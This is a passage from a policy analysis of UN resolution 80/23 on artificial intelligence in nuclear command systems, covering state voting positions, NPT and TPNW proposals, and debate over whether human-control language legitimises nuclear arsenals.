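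### Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic

Three states without nuclear weapons voted against resolution 80/23 in the full Assembly, and Reaching Critical Will lists no explanation from any of them. Argentina opposed the draft and both separate paragraphs in committee. Its most likely motive is President Javier Milei's policy of close alignment with the United States and Israel, though it sometimes votes differently from Washington, as it did in supporting the test ban draft. Argentina also seems wary of UN work on military AI in general, since it abstained on the draft on that subject and voted against two of its paragraphs. Burundi opposed both AI drafts but voted for the two disarmament drafts that the Western nuclear powers rejected, so it probably objected to the AI subject. The Central African Republic did not vote on the nuclear AI draft in committee, then opposed it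 in the Assembly. It relies on Russia for military support, and Russia had urged others to vote against the draft, but this is a weak explanation because it also voted for both disarmament drafts, which Russia opposed.

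## Non-nuclear states that ask for stronger wording

Most of America's allies abstained on resolution 80/23, but many other states without nuclear weapons supported it, and some wanted a tougher text. Some would be satisfied with one firm sentence on who decides to use a nuclear weapon, while Egypt is worried about AI at every stage of a weapon's life. Supporters also disagree about how dangerous AI is, so a change that pleases one may lose another's vote.

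### Mexico and its co-sponsors

Mexico submitted the draft with Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati and Malta. Several of these states have long campaigned against nuclear weapons. In the same session, Austria led a draft on the humanitarian consequences of nuclear weapons, and Kazakhstan and Kiribati introduced one on helping victims of nuclear use and testing. The Soviet Union carried out most of its nuclear tests in Kazakhstan, and Britain and the United States tested weapons in what is now Kiribati. Kazakhstan belongs to a Russian-led military alliance, but it sponsored Mexico's draft, which Russia urged other states to reject.

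The UN General Assembly record lists ten additional sponsors: Bolivia, Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica, the Dominican Republic, Equatorial Guinea, Honduras, Indonesia and Ireland. Nine of the sixteen sponsors are Latin American or Caribbean states. The Treaty of Tlatelolco has banned nuclear weapons in that region since the 1960s. None of the sixteen is in NATO.

According to the United Nations transcript, Mexico told the First Committee when it presented the draft on 30 October 2025 that states had often raised the concern in disarmament forums. It argued that the Assembly had to start dealing with these risks because failing to do so could lead to "a catastrophic scenario".

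The sponsors also answered Russia's view that states with nuclear weapons should discuss the subject first. In the resolution's preamble, the UN General Assembly recalls the final document of its 1978 special session on disarmament, under which "all States" should consider proposals for preventing nuclear war. The Assembly adopted that document by consensus, so Moscow had accepted the principle decades earlier.

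Braulio Fausto, a Mexican disarmament diplomat, made the case more fully in November 2026 at a forum held by the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons. Karim reports that Fausto raised some of the same dangers as the resolution, such as shorter decision times and biased information. Fausto also said, according to Karim, that governments already have to judge what other states intend and would now have to follow the behaviour of complicated programs too. If a rival suddenly put its missiles on alert, for example, a government might not know whether the rival's leader had ordered this or a program had overreacted to poor data.

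Fausto acknowledged that AI might also improve security by giving a clearer picture of events and identifying threats more accurately. The United States, Britain and France probably had these benefits in mind, among others, when they complained about the draft. Mexico could therefore probably accept a sentence about them in a later text, if its own supporters agreed.

### What Mexico gave up for votes

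Mexico began consulting other delegations in July 2025 and presented the resulting text as a joint effort, telling the committee "this is your text". It said the talks had shown that constructive dialogue, generally absent from the committee, was possible.

Egypt praised Mexico's consultations but regretted that the text had lost much of its "ambitious and robust outlook" on nuclear disarmament and "disciplined nuclear risk reduction", according to the United Nations transcript of 3 November. Mexico therefore seems to have weakened the parts on disarmament as well as those on AI. Switzerland, which praised Mexico for focusing the text better, may have been describing some of the same cuts. An earlier version may have covered more than NC3, which would also explain why Egypt complained about the narrow scope.

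Several features of the final text look like concessions, though some may have been there from the start. Governments report on their policies voluntarily and without prejudice to national security, and the Assembly created no new body to receive the reports. The preamble has a paragraph on how AI could help disarmament, and the title refers only to "possible" risks.

Switzerland said the revisions had contributed to its decision to vote in favour. Japan praised them but abstained. They did not win over any nuclear-armed state, including the United States, which had opposed a Brazilian and Norwegian group of experts on verifying disarmament because of its cost. The United States voted against Mexico's draft even though it included no budget or experts.

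Mennesson and Harjani (2026), in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*, defend the cautious approach. They argue that imposing direct constraints on states with nuclear weapons would have been unrealistic, and that the resolution is valuable because it provides a platform for gradually developing norms and confidence-building measures. Egypt could reply that the sponsors had enough votes to pass a stronger text and start the same dialogue. The sponsors probably had the votes, but the nuclear powers could more easily have dismissed a text with fewer supporters as the work of campaigners. The platform will also achieve little unless those powers take part.

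### How the supporters differ

Egypt voted for the draft but wanted stronger wording. Its delegate objected to the word "possible" in the title, saying that the risks of AI "in the entire lifecycle of nuclear weapons are real and not possible". A weapon's life cycle could include its design, production, maintenance, storage and dismantling, as well as the systems used to operate it. A text that covered all of these would affect how states develop new weapons, and nuclear-armed states would probably resist it even more strongly than a text on command systems.

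Egypt also called for an urgent discussion based on scientific evidence, "before it is too late". Such a discussion could help settle how likely AI is to cause a false alarm, but governments would need experts and probably money to hold it, both of which Mexico had left out.

Egypt had shown some reserve before the vote. On 30 October it named a dozen nuclear drafts that it sponsored, praised or asked others to support. The list included Mexico's draft on the Treaty of Tlatelolco but not Mexico's draft on AI.

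Switzerland abstained on the paragraph about AI's technical limits out of almost the opposite concern, that the wording might overstate the risks. Mexico would find it hard to satisfy both states in a later text unless one of them changed its mind because of new evidence.

Iran asked for a simpler rule, that states must never delegate nuclear decisions to autonomous systems. This would let a government automate the warnings that lead to a decision, as long as the government did not count them as part of it. Zimbabwe warned that reducing risk cannot replace disarmament. The Assembly already says this in the resolution's preamble, so Zimbabwe was stressing an existing passage more than asking for a new one.

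Not every state that voted in favour was asking for stronger rules on AI. Vietnam said it had supported every nuclear draft as a whole because of its general policy on disarmament. In that statement, it welcomed discussion of "new technologies" but did not mention AI. The 118 votes in the full Assembly are good evidence that the principle is popular, but they do not show how many governments would spend time or goodwill on a tougher text.

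### Mexico and the A Coruña text

Two months after the Assembly adopted the resolution, Mexico did not endorse the text of the REAIM summit in A Coruña. It does not appear to have given a public reason, and the possible explanations all have weaknesses.

Mexico may have seen the A Coruña text as a step backwards because it does not mention nuclear weapons or resolution 80/23. But Austria and Ireland, which also sponsored that resolution, endorsed the text. Mexico may also prefer to work through the UN, although the resolution also calls for further work in "other multilateral and regional forums", which could include REAIM. Or Mexico may want binding rules, since it supports a treaty on autonomous weapons and the A Coruña text only invites governments to follow recommendations. However, Austria endorsed the text even though it supports such a treaty too.

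Mexico may also be absent for an ordinary reason, such as a slow approval process at home. Its absence is therefore weak evidence of its views on military AI and no evidence that it has become less committed to human control of nuclear weapons.

### Proposals at the 2026 NPT conference

According to the newsletter Strategic Simplicity, the Non-Aligned Movement, the New Agenda Coalition and Brazil all asked for wording on human control before the NPT Review Conference opened in April 2026. Brazil also belongs to the coalition, along with Egypt, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and South Africa. The Non-Aligned Movement has about 120 members, so its request had wide backing, though some members probably care about the subject more than others.

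Sethi and Samudra describe the main proposals, which Indonesia also supported in some form, as requiring people to keep control over NC3. Like resolution 80/23, this wording concerns the systems used to operate nuclear weapons. Cambodia's point that no state can delegate the decision to use nuclear weapons to an automated system is narrower but less open to interpretation. It might also have been easier to save when Russia objected to the broader wording, because all five nuclear-weapon states had already said that people make this decision.

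The conference president removed the wording, but the same states also disputed the framework it belonged to. Early drafts described reducing nuclear risk as a step towards eliminating the weapons. The final draft referred instead to "strategic risk reduction". The New Agenda Coalition called the change a "speculative approach" that would allow nuclear-weapon states to attach more conditions to disarmament. It argued that states should not have to wait for "so-called strategic stability" before making progress.

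This dispute matters for human control because the drafts treated such control as a way to reduce risk. If the sentence had remained in a section on strategic risk reduction, a nuclear-weapon state could have presented human control as something to work out with its rivals once relations improved. But the coalition and the Non-Aligned Movement wanted an obligation to all the treaty's parties, regardless of those relations.

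Brazil had rejected this kind of waiting in the general debate, saying that there was no such thing as "a perfect political context" and that political decisions can change the situation between states, according to Reaching Critical Will's *NPT News in Review* (2026). Colombia, another sponsor of resolution 80/23, asked the conference for "reasonable minimum agreements in the interest of survival". It did not mention human control, but a sentence on it would seem to be a very minimal agreement, since every nuclear-weapon state already claims to maintain such control.

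### The appeal of the TPNW parties

In their declaration of 4 December 2026, the 75 parties to the TPNW called on all nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control. The declaration did not need the consent of any nuclear power.

The appeal improves on resolution 80/23 in two ways. The parties addressed every nuclear-armed state, while the Assembly's request for published policies may not apply to the four outside the NPT. The parties also named "early warning systems" alongside command, control and communications, according to the Associated Press report in the Daily Sitka Sentinel. A government that defined NC3 narrowly could claim that resolution 80/23 does not cover its early-warning satellites and radars, but the parties' warning about AI expressly includes them.

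The obvious weakness is that all nine governments that would have to act boycotted the conference. Melissa Parke, who leads the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, argued that the conference had influenced them anyway, noting that Britain had opened an inquiry into the veterans of its nuclear tests a week earlier and that France had just expanded its law on compensation for test victims. Parke's organisation campaigns for the treaty, and the timing alone does not prove that the conference caused either decision. Both decisions also concern victims of past tests, and a government can take such steps without changing how it operates its weapons today. Parke gave no similar example on AI.

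The parties' most practical decision, also about victims, was to agree on a UN-managed programme to match communities harmed by nuclear tests with offers of help. On AI, the Associated Press reports a warning and an appeal, but no plan to follow them up.

### From a principle to a ban

The demands of these states and of the Assembly can be roughly ranked by how much they require of a nuclear-armed state, from least to most.

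| Demand | What a nuclear-armed state would have to do | Who has asked for it |
|---|---|---|
| Statement of principle | Say that people control its nuclear weapons | Non-Aligned Movement, New Agenda Coalition, Brazil, TPNW parties |
| No automated decisions | Rule out letting a machine decide to use the weapons | Cambodia, Iran, General Assembly |
| Published national policy | Write these rules into doctrine and put them into practice | General Assembly |
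| Information for others | Tell other states how it applies the policy | General Assembly (voluntary) |
| Shared measures | Agree on common understandings and ways to build confidence | General Assembly |
| Wider scope | Address AI in the whole life cycle of its weapons | Egypt |
| Ban on AI in NC3 | Remove AI from its command systems or never install it | Apparently none of these states |

The UN General Assembly has already adopted demands at most levels of strength by majority vote. The states behind them failed to secure even the statement of principle in the NPT, where every party has to agree. A government that wants stronger wording therefore has to choose between a demanding text that the nuclear powers reject and a modest one that they might accept, and Mexico has tried both within a year.

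No state in this group has asked for a complete ban, which may seem surprising because a ban would remove the risk of a faulty AI system more surely than any form of supervision.

One likely reason is that a ban would be hard to define, because states would have to decide which programs count as AI. Russia's complaint that states have no agreed definition of AI would be much stronger against a ban than it was against the resolution. Inspectors would also need access to some of a state's most secret software. And a ban would exclude programs that might help analysts recognise a false alarm, a benefit Switzerland wanted the Assembly to consider.

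Opponents of nuclear weapons may have another reason. The TPNW parties want to eliminate the weapons, which would leave no command systems to put AI in. They could see a long negotiation over which software may run a nuclear arsenal as a distraction from that goal, or even as help in managing the arsenal better.

### Whether the language makes nuclear weapons look acceptable

The more modest demands raise the same worry, because a text about operating nuclear weapons safely can imply that there is a responsible way to have them. The 2022 pledge is the clearest example, since the United States, Britain and France made it in a paper on "responsible practices" for nuclear-weapon states.

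Equatorial Guinea made a similar objection in November 2025, but to Japan's annual disarmament draft. It said that the draft implicitly distinguished between legitimate and illegitimate nuclear-weapon states, and that no nuclear weapons are "responsible or acceptable". It evidently did not see this fault in Mexico's draft, which it co-sponsored.

A government could use a UN text on human control to argue for buying new nuclear weapons, even though its sponsors wrote it to reduce a danger. In 2035, for example, a defence minister might ask parliament to pay for a new nuclear missile. If a critic objected that the weapon was too dangerous, the minister could reply that trained officers supervise every part of the command system, as the United Nations demands.

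Mexico anticipated this problem and told the committee that states must read the measures with the expectation that complete nuclear disarmament will follow, and that only the total elimination of the weapons can guarantee against their risk. The sponsors put the phrase "pending the total elimination of nuclear weapons" into each of the three paragraphs on human control, so the minister's critic could quote the same resolution in reply.

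In the declaration that contains their appeal on human control, the TPNW parties went further and condemned "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence concepts, doctrines and policies", as Jiji Press reports in *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026). They also called it imperative to end reliance on nuclear weapons immediately. Their appeal therefore does not imply approval of nuclear arsenals, even well-supervised ones.

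This reply makes clear what the sponsors meant, but other governments can quote the demand and leave out the condition. The nuclear powers also give up little by accepting the condition. They accepted similar language about total elimination in 2010 and have kept modernising their arsenals. The period "pending" elimination could last most of a century. At the forum where Fausto spoke, the Italian member of parliament Laura Boldrini said that states are paying for nuclear systems designed to operate until 2085, and in some cases beyond 2100.

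The 2026 NPT conference offers some evidence that wording can drift towards acceptance. Sethi and Samudra describe how the drafts replaced concern about the consequences of "any use" of nuclear weapons with concern about "nuclear war", which could imply that a single limited strike is less serious. Mexico called this an attempt to "trivialise the use of nuclear weapons". But the change was in the passage on humanitarian consequences, and the wording on human control did not cause it.

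The sponsors also have a good practical argument. A false alarm could start a nuclear war this year, and refusing to discuss human control would not remove any warheads. Similarly, governments agree on rules for treating prisoners of war without approving of war. All six original sponsors belong to the treaty that bans nuclear weapons. They had more reason than most states to worry that the text would make the weapons seem acceptable, but they still thought it was worth having.

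The nuclear-armed states' votes also count against the objection. None of them supported resolution 80/23, though at least some should have been glad to if it made their arsenals look acceptable. They may have had other reasons for withholding support, such as the breadth of the demand. Still, the wording seems more likely to make arsenals look acceptable when nuclear powers write it to describe how responsibly they already behave than when their critics write it as a condition that applies until the weapons are gone.
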